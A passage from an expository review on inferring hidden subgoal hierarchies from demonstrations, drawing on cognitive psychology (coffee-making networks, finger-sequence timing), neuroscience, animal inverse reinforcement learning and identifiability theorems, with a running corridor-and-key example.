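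To evaluate a program, the method generates other plans that would have achieved the same goals. A detour is evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan would have been better without that subgoal. The method also measures how much each added requirement narrows the range of efficient movements. If one in twenty efficient ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps the mug upright, an upright mug is about twenty times as probable under a program that requires it as under one that doesn't. In the corridor, requiring the walker to visit the key excludes no route to the exit, so this comparison would not support adding the subgoal.

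Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that many programs can describe the same demonstration, and that the search needs a prior to choose among them. A model trained on images and text proposes candidates using what it has learned about people's usual goals. The planner then scores the candidates, and their weights add up to 1. An explanation the model never proposes gets no weight, even if it would have fitted the demonstration well.

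With one demonstration, the method's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of comparable systems without this inference, and with three demonstrations, the gap was 28 points. To succeed, a program must capture what the task requires in those scenes, but it need not divide the task as the demonstrator did, because programs with different subgoals can lead the robot to the same correct result.

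## Studies of people and animals that measure more than actions

Psychologists studied the problem of hidden hierarchies before robots learned from demonstrations. In 1951, Karl Lashley argued that people cannot choose each action from the previous one alone, because the same action leads to different ones in different tasks. Someone who has stirred a cup may reach for the cream or take a sip. The person must therefore keep some record of the larger task, which Lashley called a schema. Later psychologists described schemas as nested, so that making tea contains pouring, and pouring contains lifting the pot.

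Lashley's argument shows that people need memory, but not that the memory has separate, nested parts. Psychologists have tried to find out whether it does by studying errors, response times, brain activity and people's own reports.

### Making coffee without schemas

In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) trained a neural network to make instant coffee and tea. At each step, the network receives a description of the object it is looking at and the object in its hand, and selects one action, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". The 50 units between its input and output also receive their own previous activity, so they can carry information from earlier steps. The network has no unit that stands for "add sugar" or "make coffee".

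The network learned four versions of the coffee task and two of the tea task. Coffee making always starts with the grounds and ends with drinking, but the sugar and cream can go in in either order, and the sugar can come from a packet or a bowl. After training, the network made no mistakes in 300 test runs. When it added sugar from a packet, its internal activity followed almost the same path for both drinks, with a slight shift that depended on the drink.

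A program with nested routines could produce the same six sequences, and so could a list of six recipes with a marker for the current step. The network shows that an agent can perform a hierarchical task without a separate internal part for each subtask. Botvinick and Plaut studied the mistakes people make to try to learn whether people also work this way.

They disturbed the network by adding random noise to its internal activity after each step. With a little noise, it mostly made errors where one subtask ended and another began, and it then performed a whole subtask at the wrong time. It might add sugar twice or put cream in the tea, much as distracted people do. People also tend to slip from a rare task into a common one, and so did the network. Its odds of putting cream in tea were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee in training, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common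 as tea.

With more noise, the subtasks themselves broke up. The share of actions that belonged to no completed subtask rose steadily with the noise, from 0.01 to 0.58. This breakdown resembles action disorganization syndrome, in which brain damage disrupts everyday tasks such as making breakfast.

Cooper and Shallice published the main competing model, a hierarchical one, in 2000. It also simulates making coffee, but it has explicit units for schemas and goals. Botvinick and Plaut compare the two models as follows.

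| Finding in people | Recurrent network | Hierarchical model of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct coffee making | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Several kinds of error | Reproduced by adding noise | Many reproduced, by different changes for different errors |
| Repeating a whole subtask after doing others | Reproduced | Only with special mechanisms |
| Omissions make up a larger share of errors in more impaired patients | Reproduced | Not reproduced |

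The network matched patients' errors only approximately. At a moderate noise level, 77% of its errors were omissions, compared with about 30–40% across studies of patients, although omissions were a large majority in the most impaired patients. The rise in omissions depended partly on the training data. Besides the recipes, the network had learned 267 single-step examples of plausible actions on the objects. Looking at things, picking them up and putting them down were acceptable in many of these examples, so when noise disrupted the network, it defaulted to those actions and left subtasks unfinished.

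### Interruptions and goals

The network also predicted, as earlier models had not, that noise in the middle of a subtask would cause more errors than noise near its end. Suppose someone has added sugar and is adding cream. The network's internal states for "sugar added" and "sugar not yet added" are most alike halfway through adding the cream, so noise can most easily turn one into the other at that point. The mistake appears only when the network chooses the next subtask. In a simulation, a burst of noise in the middle of the subtask caused many errors at the next transition, while the same burst near the end caused none.

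Botvinick and Bylsma tested this by interrupting people who were repeatedly making coffee. As predicted, interruptions in the middle of a subtask led to more errors than interruptions at the end. This is stronger evidence than a fit to known errors, because the prediction came before the data. A schema model could still explain the result if people choose the next subtask shortly before they finish the current one, because an interruption at the end would then come too late to affect the choice.

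Cooper and Shallice replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006) by comparing the network with their own model. They defended the traditional view that schemas and goals help cause behavior, whereas Botvinick and Plaut had treated them, at least in routine tasks, as descriptions of what the network does. Botvinick and Plaut answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of the program for basic claims of the theory.

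*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* criticizes the network because it learns in an implausible way and does not explain why human behavior is directed at goals. For example, someone who wants a sweet drink can use honey if the sugar runs out, even if they have never done so before. In two experiments, *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* found that people readily adapt a routine to changed circumstances, and that their choices depend on more than which steps have usually occurred together. These results count against a model that relies only on such associations, but they do not show how many levels of goals people have.

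How much a person relies on explicit goals may also change with practice. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) combines control by intentions with actions that the surroundings trigger, and in the model, learning gradually reduces the need for control by intentions. A beginner and an expert could then make coffee with the same movements but rely on explicit goals to different degrees.

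Both sides of the dispute expect slips to cluster where subtasks meet. Slips are therefore useful evidence about boundaries, but much weaker evidence about whether the person stores the subtasks as separate units.

### Timing and the shape of movements

A list of actions omits how and when a person performed them, and these details can reveal what the person is preparing to do. Wright gives an example from speech in *Controlling Sequential Motor Activity*. People already round their lips for the last vowel of "construe" during the "str" before it, but they do not do this in "constrict". A dictionary would transcribe the two words identically up to the last vowel, but a recording of the lips could distinguish them several sounds earlier.

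Wright argues that such early effects of later actions are good evidence of planning, especially when the effect and the action are far apart. Neighboring movements can also affect each other because their commands overlap in the muscles. In the corridor, if the walker turned the key to the right angle long before reaching the door, the observer would have evidence of an aim beyond what the ten moves provide.

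The timing of actions may reveal how they are nested. Rosenbaum, Kenny and Derr proposed in 1983 that people produce a rapid sequence by working through a tree of smaller and smaller units. Rosenbaum, Hindorff and Munro (1987) explain in *Scheduling and Programming of Rapid Finger Sequences* that the delay before each response depends on the length of the path through the tree.

Suppose eight key presses form two groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Getting from one press to the next means going up the tree to a shared branching point and down again. This takes two steps within a pair, four between pairs and six between the groups of four. If every step takes equally long, the seven gaps between presses should have lengths in the ratio

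2 : 4 : 2 : 6 : 2 : 4 : 2.

An observer could then infer both the boundaries and their levels. The model would also distinguish the two grammars for the string abc, because the tree [[a b] c] predicts a longer gap before c, while [a [b c]] predicts a longer gap before b. In line with this, *The problem of serial order in behavior* (2007) reports that the time between responses can increase with the size of the phrase about to begin.

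This inference works only if people unpack the plan during the gaps. In an experiment by Rosenbaum and colleagues, eight students had to choose quickly between two finger sequences that differed in the last or second-to-last press. They started longer sequences sooner, with an average delay before the first press of 456 milliseconds for three presses, 398 for four and 377 for six. Under an earlier version of the tree model, in which people finish checking the whole plan before they start, longer sequences should have started later.

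Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded that people begin the presses they are sure of while still preparing the uncertain one. They delay the start just enough to avoid a pause later, so they can start sooner when they have more known presses to fill the time. People can therefore plan while moving smoothly, so the absence of a pause does not show that there was no boundary.

### When a pause is only a difficult movement

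The same experiment shows why a long gap is also ambiguous. In the six-press sequences, students pressed four times with the ring finger of one hand and then once each with two fingers of the other. The average gaps, in milliseconds, were:

| Uncertain press | Before press 2 | Before press 3 | Before press 4 | Before press 5 | Before press 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 181 | 175 | 162 | 182 | 111 |
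| Sixth | 174 | 164 | 159 | 178 | 114 |

The last gap might be short because the last two presses belong to one unit, or because two different fingers make them and can overlap their movements. The first three gaps come from repeated presses by the same finger, which has to lift before it can press again. The hands change in the gap before press 5, so that gap could be a boundary or just the time needed to switch hands. It is about equally long whichever press is uncertain, so uncertainty about press 5 is unlikely to be the main cause.

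*Sequential and Biomechanical Factors Constrain Timing and Motion in Tapping* examines how finger mechanics and the surrounding sequence affect timing. Wright describes the general difficulty as unknown layers of filtering between the observer and the brain processes that plan a movement.

Psychologists use "chunk" to mean a group of movements that a person prepares as one unit. *Striatal and Hippocampal Involvement in Motor Sequence Chunking* describes the usual sign of a chunk as a slow first response followed by fast responses of similar duration. Acuna and colleagues (2014) inferred chunks from errors as well as response times. If a pause is twice as likely at a boundary between chunks as elsewhere, and an error is three times as likely, observing both multiplies the odds of a boundary by six, provided the two signs are independent. A difficult finger movement can break this independence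 by making a press both slower and less accurate.

Variation between repetitions can also help identify chunks. A weak finger delays its own press by a similar amount every time, whereas the presses in a chunk might speed up and slow down together. *Dynamic Sensorimotor Planning during Long-Term Sequence Learning* estimates chunk size from such correlations between successive response times. Chunk size was related to speed on days 2 to 5 of training, but not after chunk size leveled off, so fast performance alone is poor evidence of large chunks. Correlated times are not conclusive either, because wandering attention can slow several neighboring presses at once.

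A pause may also reflect uncertainty about what comes next. In the model in *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off*, the first press of a chunk is slow because people are unsure which chunk will follow, while the remaining presses are predictable. But someone who had learned no chunks, only how often each key follows another, would slow down at the same points.

An experimenter could control for both alternatives by teaching two sets of people the same key sequence, grouped differently for each set. The finger movements and the order of the keys would be identical, so any difference in where people paused would have to come from the grouping they had learned.

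### A package that jumps

Brain activity can show whether an intermediate aim matters to someone even if the aim does not change what they do. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues (2011) used a task in which a courier collects a package and delivers it to a house. During the trip, the package sometimes jumps to a new place, which the experimenters can choose so that the distance to the package changes but the total distance to the house does not.

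Suppose the courier is 6 units from the package, and the package is 4 units from the house. The package then jumps to a point 3 units from the courier and 7 from the house, so the total distance is still 10. If delivery is worth 100 and each unit of travel subtracts 1, the trip is worth 90 both before and after the jump.

Many theories of learning rely on a prediction error, the difference between what an agent expected and what it now expects or receives. In its usual form, this is

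δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the immediate reward and V is the value of a state. A flat learner that cares only about delivery has no reason to respond to the jump. It receives no reward at that moment, and the value of the trip remains 90. (The jump takes no time, so no discount applies.)

A hierarchical learner also evaluates its progress toward the package. If it treats reaching the package as worth 100 for this purpose, the value of that subtask rises from 94 to 97, which gives a prediction error of 3. If the package instead jumped to a point 8 units from the courier and 2 from the house, the error would be −2, even though the delivery as a whole would be going as well as before.

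*Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* reports that neuroimaging data from Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues and Diuk and colleagues support the existence of prediction errors for both goals and subgoals. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* describes the Diuk experiment as a gambling task with nested choices, designed to find separate error signals for different levels at the same time.

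These signals can rule out some explanations that behavior alone cannot. Potential shaping could move 30 of the 100 points from the delivery to the package without changing the courier's route. The value of the trip would also stay at 90 after the jump, so a flat learner with this shaped reward would still have no prediction error.

But a flat learner might enjoy collecting packages and receive an extra 30 points for each one. With a discount factor of 0.9, those points are worth about 15.9 when the package is 6 units away and 21.9 when it is 3 units away, if each unit takes one time step. The jump would therefore produce a positive prediction error without any hierarchy. The courier would still take the same route, because it has to collect the package anyway. The neural signal is evidence that the package has some value of its own to the person, but it does not show whether that value belongs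 to a subgoal or a final goal.

Any jump might also produce a response because it is surprising. Moving the package to its mirror image across the straight line from courier to house could test this. Both distances would stay the same, so a response to surprise should remain and a response to subgoal progress should disappear. Even a well-controlled result would show little about how people divide tasks on their own, because participants are instructed to collect a package.

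How people learn from feedback provides evidence of a hierarchy without brain recordings. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* compared flat and hierarchical models of how earlier feedback influenced people's later choices. The hierarchical family explained the choices better, with roughly 99% confidence (an exceedance probability of 0.99). That confidence depends on which flat models the experimenters included, and a flat model with more memory might have done better.

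### Asking people where they would go through

Researchers can also ask people for their subgoals. Solway and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, studied navigation on a graph, a set of places with links between some of them. They proposed that people divide a graph into the regions that give the shortest description of good routes, so that parts of one route can be reused in others.

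*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes an experiment in which ten people learned to travel between pairs of places on a graph with distinct communities. On some trials, they had to name one place on the shortest route between two communities. They overwhelmingly chose the bottleneck that connects the two communities, although other places on the route would also have been correct.

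The answers help show which place a person thinks of first, but they may not show whether the person plans in separate stages. Every route between the communities passes through the bottleneck, so people visit it often during training and may name it because they remember it best. The question may also create the subgoal it is meant to detect, since someone who normally plans the whole route at once still has to name a single place. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* also reproduces this preference with a different model of how people find communities.

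Correa and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, compared the theories on a larger scale. They propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the resulting route much worse. They analyzed 11,117 planning tasks on different graphs to see where the theories disagreed, then tested 806 people on 30 randomly sampled graphs. Their theory matched people's answers better than two rival theories of good decomposition, including that of Solway and colleagues.

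Betweenness, the share of shortest routes that pass through a place, matched the answers best. Their theory helps to justify this simple measure. In the corridor, the number of pairs of cells with cell k between them is k(10 − k). This is 25 for cell 5, 24 for the key's cell and 21 for the door's, so by this measure the best subgoal would be cell 5, which is empty. Betweenness is a property of the map and can be calculated without assuming that anyone plans in stages.

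Some of the difference in fit may come from how Correa and colleagues translated each theory into predictions. For the theory of Solway and colleagues, they gave a place the value 1 if it had a neighbor in another region and 0 otherwise. This predictor cannot explain why people name one boundary place more often than another, whereas betweenness can rank them all.

The coffee dispute also applies to reports of subgoals. *Learning to Decompose* finds that human-like preferences emerge in neural networks that learn to navigate graphs. If so, a preference for bottlenecks is weak evidence that people store a separate hierarchy of regions and subgoals.

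### Changing motives in mice

Mice can't report their subgoals, so researchers often try to infer their motives from long recordings of movement. In *Inverse reinforcement learning with switching rewards and history dependency for characterizing animal behaviors* (2025), Ke, Wu and colleagues describe behavior as a series of hidden modes, each with its own reward function. A mouse in a maze might seek water in one mode and explore in another. The model also accounts for the animal's history. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) belong to the same line of research.

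*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) allows rewards to vary over time in a different way. It fits the weights of recurring patterns of behavior, called motifs, then calculates the reward by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next. The paper tests the method first in simulations with known rewards, then on mice moving through a maze and mice behaving freely. The discounted value can be computed only for a limited set of separate states and actions, so the paper checks the inferred rewards in the simulations and the maze but not in the free behavior.

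The subtraction resembles the one in Cao and colleagues' theorem, so a soft-optimal mouse's choices likewise do not uniquely determine its reward unless the model restricts what the reward can depend on.

The formula also evaluates the next state using the mouse's present motives, as though they would never change. Suppose a mouse drinks and then explores. It may have planned both from the start, as two stages of one outing, or it may have wanted only water until it was no longer thirsty. A model of switching rewards describes both cases as a change from one mode to another, so it may locate the change but cannot show whether drinking and exploring belonged to a larger plan.

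The number of modes is even harder to interpret. Researchers can choose it by cross-validation, like the number of options. But if thirst declines gradually, they may find two modes in a short recording and five in a longer one. The number would then depend on the amount of data, even though the mouse had one steadily changing motive.

The inferred modes also depend on how much history the model allows. Suppose a mouse alternates between the left and right arms of a maze. One explanation has two modes, "go left" and "go right", which switch after every visit. Another has a single mode in which the mouse prefers the arm it did not visit last. Both predict the same choices, so comparing their predictions cannot show which is correct. Even if the observer knew the correct modes, there could still be several ways to group them into larger ones, as with any hidden states.

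An independent measurement would better test what a mode means. For example, researchers could record how much water each mouse received before the session, leave that out of the model, and check whether mice that received less spend more time in the supposed water-seeking mode. A positive result could support the label "water seeking", but not the claim that the mouse treats water as a stage in a larger plan.

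## Demonstrations in altered environments

In the original corridor, everyone who walks to the exit passes the key because there is no other route. An experimenter can add another route and watch the same demonstrator again. Explanations that predict the same actions in the original corridor may predict different actions in the altered one.

### Moving the key into an alcove

Suppose the experimenter leaves the door open and moves the key from cell 4 into an alcove beside that cell. Fetching the key now takes one extra step in and one back out, which subtracts 4 points under the earlier undiscounted payoffs, and the key has no further use.

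| Walker | Steps in the original corridor | Steps in the altered corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only the exit and has no subgoals | 10 | 10 |
| Always follows the plan "key, door, exit" | 10 | 12 |
| Plans with subgoals but drops those it no longer needs | 10 | 10 |
| Has no subgoals but values the key at 30 points | 10 | 12 |

A walker that takes ten steps treated the key as at most a waypoint. The route does not determine the depth of the walker's subgoal hierarchy, because a planner that drops useless subgoals takes the same route as one that never had any. A walker whose subgoal was to stand in cell 4, with or without the key, would also take ten steps.

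A walker that takes twelve steps pursues the key even when it is useless, either because it values the key or because it follows its old plan without checking. The experimenter can separate these cases by making the alcove deeper. A walker that values the key at 30 points would fetch it from seven cells deep, where the detour loses 28 points, but not from eight cells deep, where it loses 32. A walker that never revises its plan would fetch it from either depth.

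The test works only if the walker can see that the door is open before it reaches cell 4. Otherwise, a walker that wants only the exit might fetch the key as a precaution. A single walk may also be misleading, because a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 that wants only the exit enters the alcove by mistake about once for every 55 times it steps right from cell 4.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar test on a trained network. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, and the test reversed this ratio. The agent then went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half of them were useful. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display, which suggests that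 it pursued anything that looked like a key.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) classifies mazes by whether they distinguish an agent that wants only chests from one that also wants keys. Most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests barely do, because both agents need nearly every key to open chests. Mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests usually do, because collecting all the keys delays opening the chests. In either kind of maze, an agent could make the same detours for keys with or without a hierarchy of subgoals.

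### Interrupting the walk

An interruption can provide evidence about boundaries. Suppose that in the original corridor, just as the walker enters cell 6, a coin worth 20 points appears behind it in cell 5. If every option runs to its end, the three original explanations predict different walks:

- A walker with one goal that reconsiders at every step turns back at once and takes 12 steps in total.
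- A walker with the sequence "key, door, exit" first reaches the door, then goes back for the coin, and takes 14 steps.
- A walker with the nested plan cannot stop "leave" before it reaches the exit, so it ignores the coin and takes 10 steps.

The coin would change the steps themselves, which the package's jump in the delivery experiment did not, so no brain recording would be necessary. The 14-step walk would be the most informative, because a flat planner that reacts at once would never produce it. If the coin is worth fetching from cell 7, it is even more worth fetching from cell 6.

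However, a flat planner that takes one step to notice the coin would also turn back at the door. To check for this delay, the experimenter could make the coin appear in cell 4 when the walker enters cell 5. A flat planner with the delay would then turn back at cell 6, whereas a walker that finishes its current option would still turn back at the door.

The three predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about when options end. A nested planner that may abandon both levels at any step takes 12 steps, like the flat planner. A walker with the sequence also takes 10 steps if it always heads for the exit after the door. The interruption therefore shows when a walker is willing to change course, but not how many levels its plan has. No series of interruptions could set an upper limit on depth, because an observer can add the option "do the whole task" to an explanation in every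 environment at once.

### Choosing environments to recover a reward

Several theorems establish how much altered environments can reveal about rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who chooses the environments. In an example similar to the altered corridor, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to x that passes through y. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. Moving the walls reveals that y has value of its own. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which limits how much more x can be worth than y.

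In their main theorem, the observer can make any action lead from any state to any other. The method has two stages:

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Where the agent stays shows which state is worth at least as much. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and the same procedure in reverse finds the worst.
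2. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Each choice halves the range in which the state's value can lie.

One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. About 15 environments are enough for 11 states and an error of 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

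The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and stays the same across environments, and that the agent behaves optimally in each one. Under these assumptions, the theorem determines the reward up to its unit and zero point, but it cannot rule out a constant reward, under which any behavior is optimal. New environments cannot test whether the agent behaves optimally, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged in every environment.

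These environments provide little evidence about hierarchy because the agent only chooses between staying and moving, so it hardly has to plan and needs no subgoals. They could show that a walker values the key, but not whether it treats getting the key as a subgoal of a longer trip.

Amin and Singh consider complete control over the environment unrealistic, so they also tested an observer who can only build walls. In a simulated grid of 100 cells, one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer saw the agent's best action in every cell. After 25 mazes, chosen one at a time to rule out as many rewards as possible, the largest error in any cell's inferred reward averaged 0.27. With randomly chosen mazes it was 0.97, almost as large as the smaller rewards. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5.

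*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses multiple tasks to resolve ambiguity about the reward and aims to generalize to new tasks. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Its algorithm selects environments, then the feedback to give in each. The paper calls this approach hierarchical, referring to the two stages of selection rather than to the demonstrator's plans.

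### When two environments are enough

A soft-optimal demonstrator's behavior in a single environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to econometric work from 2002. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the demonstrator in two environments, or under two discount factors, can remove this ambiguity.

Their formula for the reward in terms of a policy and a value function v applies in both environments. If the reward is the same, then for every state s and action a,

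λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)],

where the subscripts indicate the environment and each E averages over the next states s′. The observer knows everything except v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, so the equations can determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the behavior of two demonstrators identifies the reward up to a constant. The observer puts the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ in a matrix with one row for each state-action pair. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. A similar test covers three or more demonstrators.

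Small changes to an environment are not enough to identify the reward. If the discount factor stays the same, only moves whose outcomes differ between the two environments can help rule out a shaping term. In the earlier grid of 25 cells, the reward had 24 free numbers. Adding a wall between two cells changes at most two moves, one from each side, which leaves at least 22 of those numbers free. A change that affects every move is much more useful. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 cells in which moves went to a random neighboring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. These two environments were enough to identify the reward.

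If only the discount factor differs, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator. The corridor satisfies this condition, so observing a patient and an impatient walker with the same reward would identify that reward, provided both were soft-optimal.

Requiring a fixed reward for each state and action is strict. In the original corridor, stepping right from cell 3 gets the key, and under this requirement the step must earn the same reward after the key has moved to the alcove. The reward could instead depend on what the step achieves, such as holding the key. But if the reward can depend freely on both the current and the next state, potential shaping preserves the best behavior in every layout with the same discount factor, so new layouts cannot remove the ambiguity that shaping creates.

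The altered corridor was informative because we assumed that only the key, the exit and the number of steps could matter to the walker. Rolland and colleagues analyze restrictions of this kind, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their 400-state model of a firm's investments, two environments did not identify an unrestricted reward. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of three known financial quantities, the same two environments identified it exactly.

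They also prove that some rewards remain unidentifiable with any number of demonstrators. If the state includes something like the weather, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, adding a reward for sunny days doesn't change the agent's behavior. An observer may still be able to predict what the agent will do. In a simulated windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to find the best policy under new patterns, although they didn't identify the reward.

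### Whether options stay fixed when the task changes

These theorems keep the reward fixed and let the policy adapt to each environment. An option contains its own policy, so one must decide which parts of the option stay the same across environments. Cao and colleagues motivate their work with the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, which is a reason to doubt that options stay fixed.

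The option "get the key" could carry over to the altered corridor in several ways. If the option keeps the same movements, the walker steps right until cell 4, where the option ends without the key, and the walk takes 10 steps. If the option keeps the same goal, the walker enters the alcove and the walk takes 12 steps. If the walker chooses its subgoals again, it skips the key and the walk also takes 10 steps. An observer therefore cannot tell from a 10-step walk whether the walker abandoned the option or repeated its old movements.

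If subgoals do stay fixed, altered environments can reveal a lot about them. Suppose a walker has one of the 512 lists of intermediate cells and visits every cell on it. The experimenter leaves the door open and adds shortcuts that skip the odd-numbered cells, so that one step leads from cell 0 to cell 2, from cell 2 to cell 4, and so on. The walker then visits an odd-numbered cell only if it is on the list. A second corridor with shortcuts past cells 2, 4, 6 and 8 tests the even-numbered cells. Two walks without mistakes would reveal the entire list, but not how the walker groups its subgoals into larger ones.

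A walker that revises its subgoals would take every shortcut, and its walks would not reveal which subgoals it had in the original corridor. Theories in which people choose subgoals to save computation predict such revisions, because a new map changes which subgoals save the most computation. If the options can differ freely between environments, each new environment adds unknowns as well as data.

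A non-exhaustive search for work from 2025 and 2026 on inverse reinforcement learning in several environments found no theorem that covers options. Such a theorem would have to state which parts of an option carry over between environments. Recent theory, including that of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, describes demonstrators by rewards and by policies that depend only on the state and time step.

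### Intervening on subgoals

Related research does include subgoals, but it concerns which ones the environment requires. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must find out which subgoals make others possible. In the paper's example, a craftsman needs both wood and stone to make a pickaxe and earns a reward only for the pickaxe.

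The learner first practices the subgoals that have no prerequisites. It then achieves some of these, acts randomly, and records which new subgoals become achievable. For example, getting stone alone makes no new subgoal achievable, but getting both wood and stone makes the pickaxe achievable. The learner practices each new subgoal and repeats the process until it can reach the final goal.

Khorasani and colleagues call the prerequisites of a subgoal its parents. An AND subgoal needs all its parents, and an OR subgoal needs at least one. If subgoals stay achieved once the learner reaches them, the learner can identify every "discoverable" parent. A parent of an AND subgoal is discoverable if the learner can achieve all the other parents without it. A parent of an OR subgoal is discoverable if the learner can achieve it without any of the others.

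Such a learner could not discover one of the links in the corridor. Suppose the exit requires both an open door and the key, perhaps because a guard checks for the key. The learner cannot open the door without the key, so it can never test whether an open door is enough on its own. An experimenter can test this by leaving the door open, which changes the environment itself instead of acting within its rules.

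A second theorem concerns finding a subgoal's parents from noisy data. The learner predicts whether the subgoal will be achieved at the next step by weighting each subgoal already achieved, with a penalty for every nonzero weight. Under a simplified model of the environment, for some penalty size, the subgoals with positive weights in the best solution are the parents. In their experiments, Khorasani and colleagues instead penalized the total size of the weights, so the theorem does not directly cover the program they ran.

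They tested the program in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft and compared its inferred links with those of an earlier causal discovery method:

| Method | Missing links | Extra links | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khorasani and colleagues | 6.0 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| Earlier method | 4.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 |

The new method missed slightly more true links but added far fewer false ones. The learner also reached the final goal with less training than the other hierarchical methods tested, partly because it first explored subgoals with a large estimated effect on that goal.

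Even a perfect map of these links would not reveal a demonstrator's intentions. All three explanations of the corridor have the same map, because the key makes it possible to open the door under each of them. The levels in the learner's hierarchy reflect chains of prerequisites rather than the depth of a plan, because the program places each subgoal at least one level above its highest parent. A demonstrator could follow such a chain with a flat plan or group its steps in any way.
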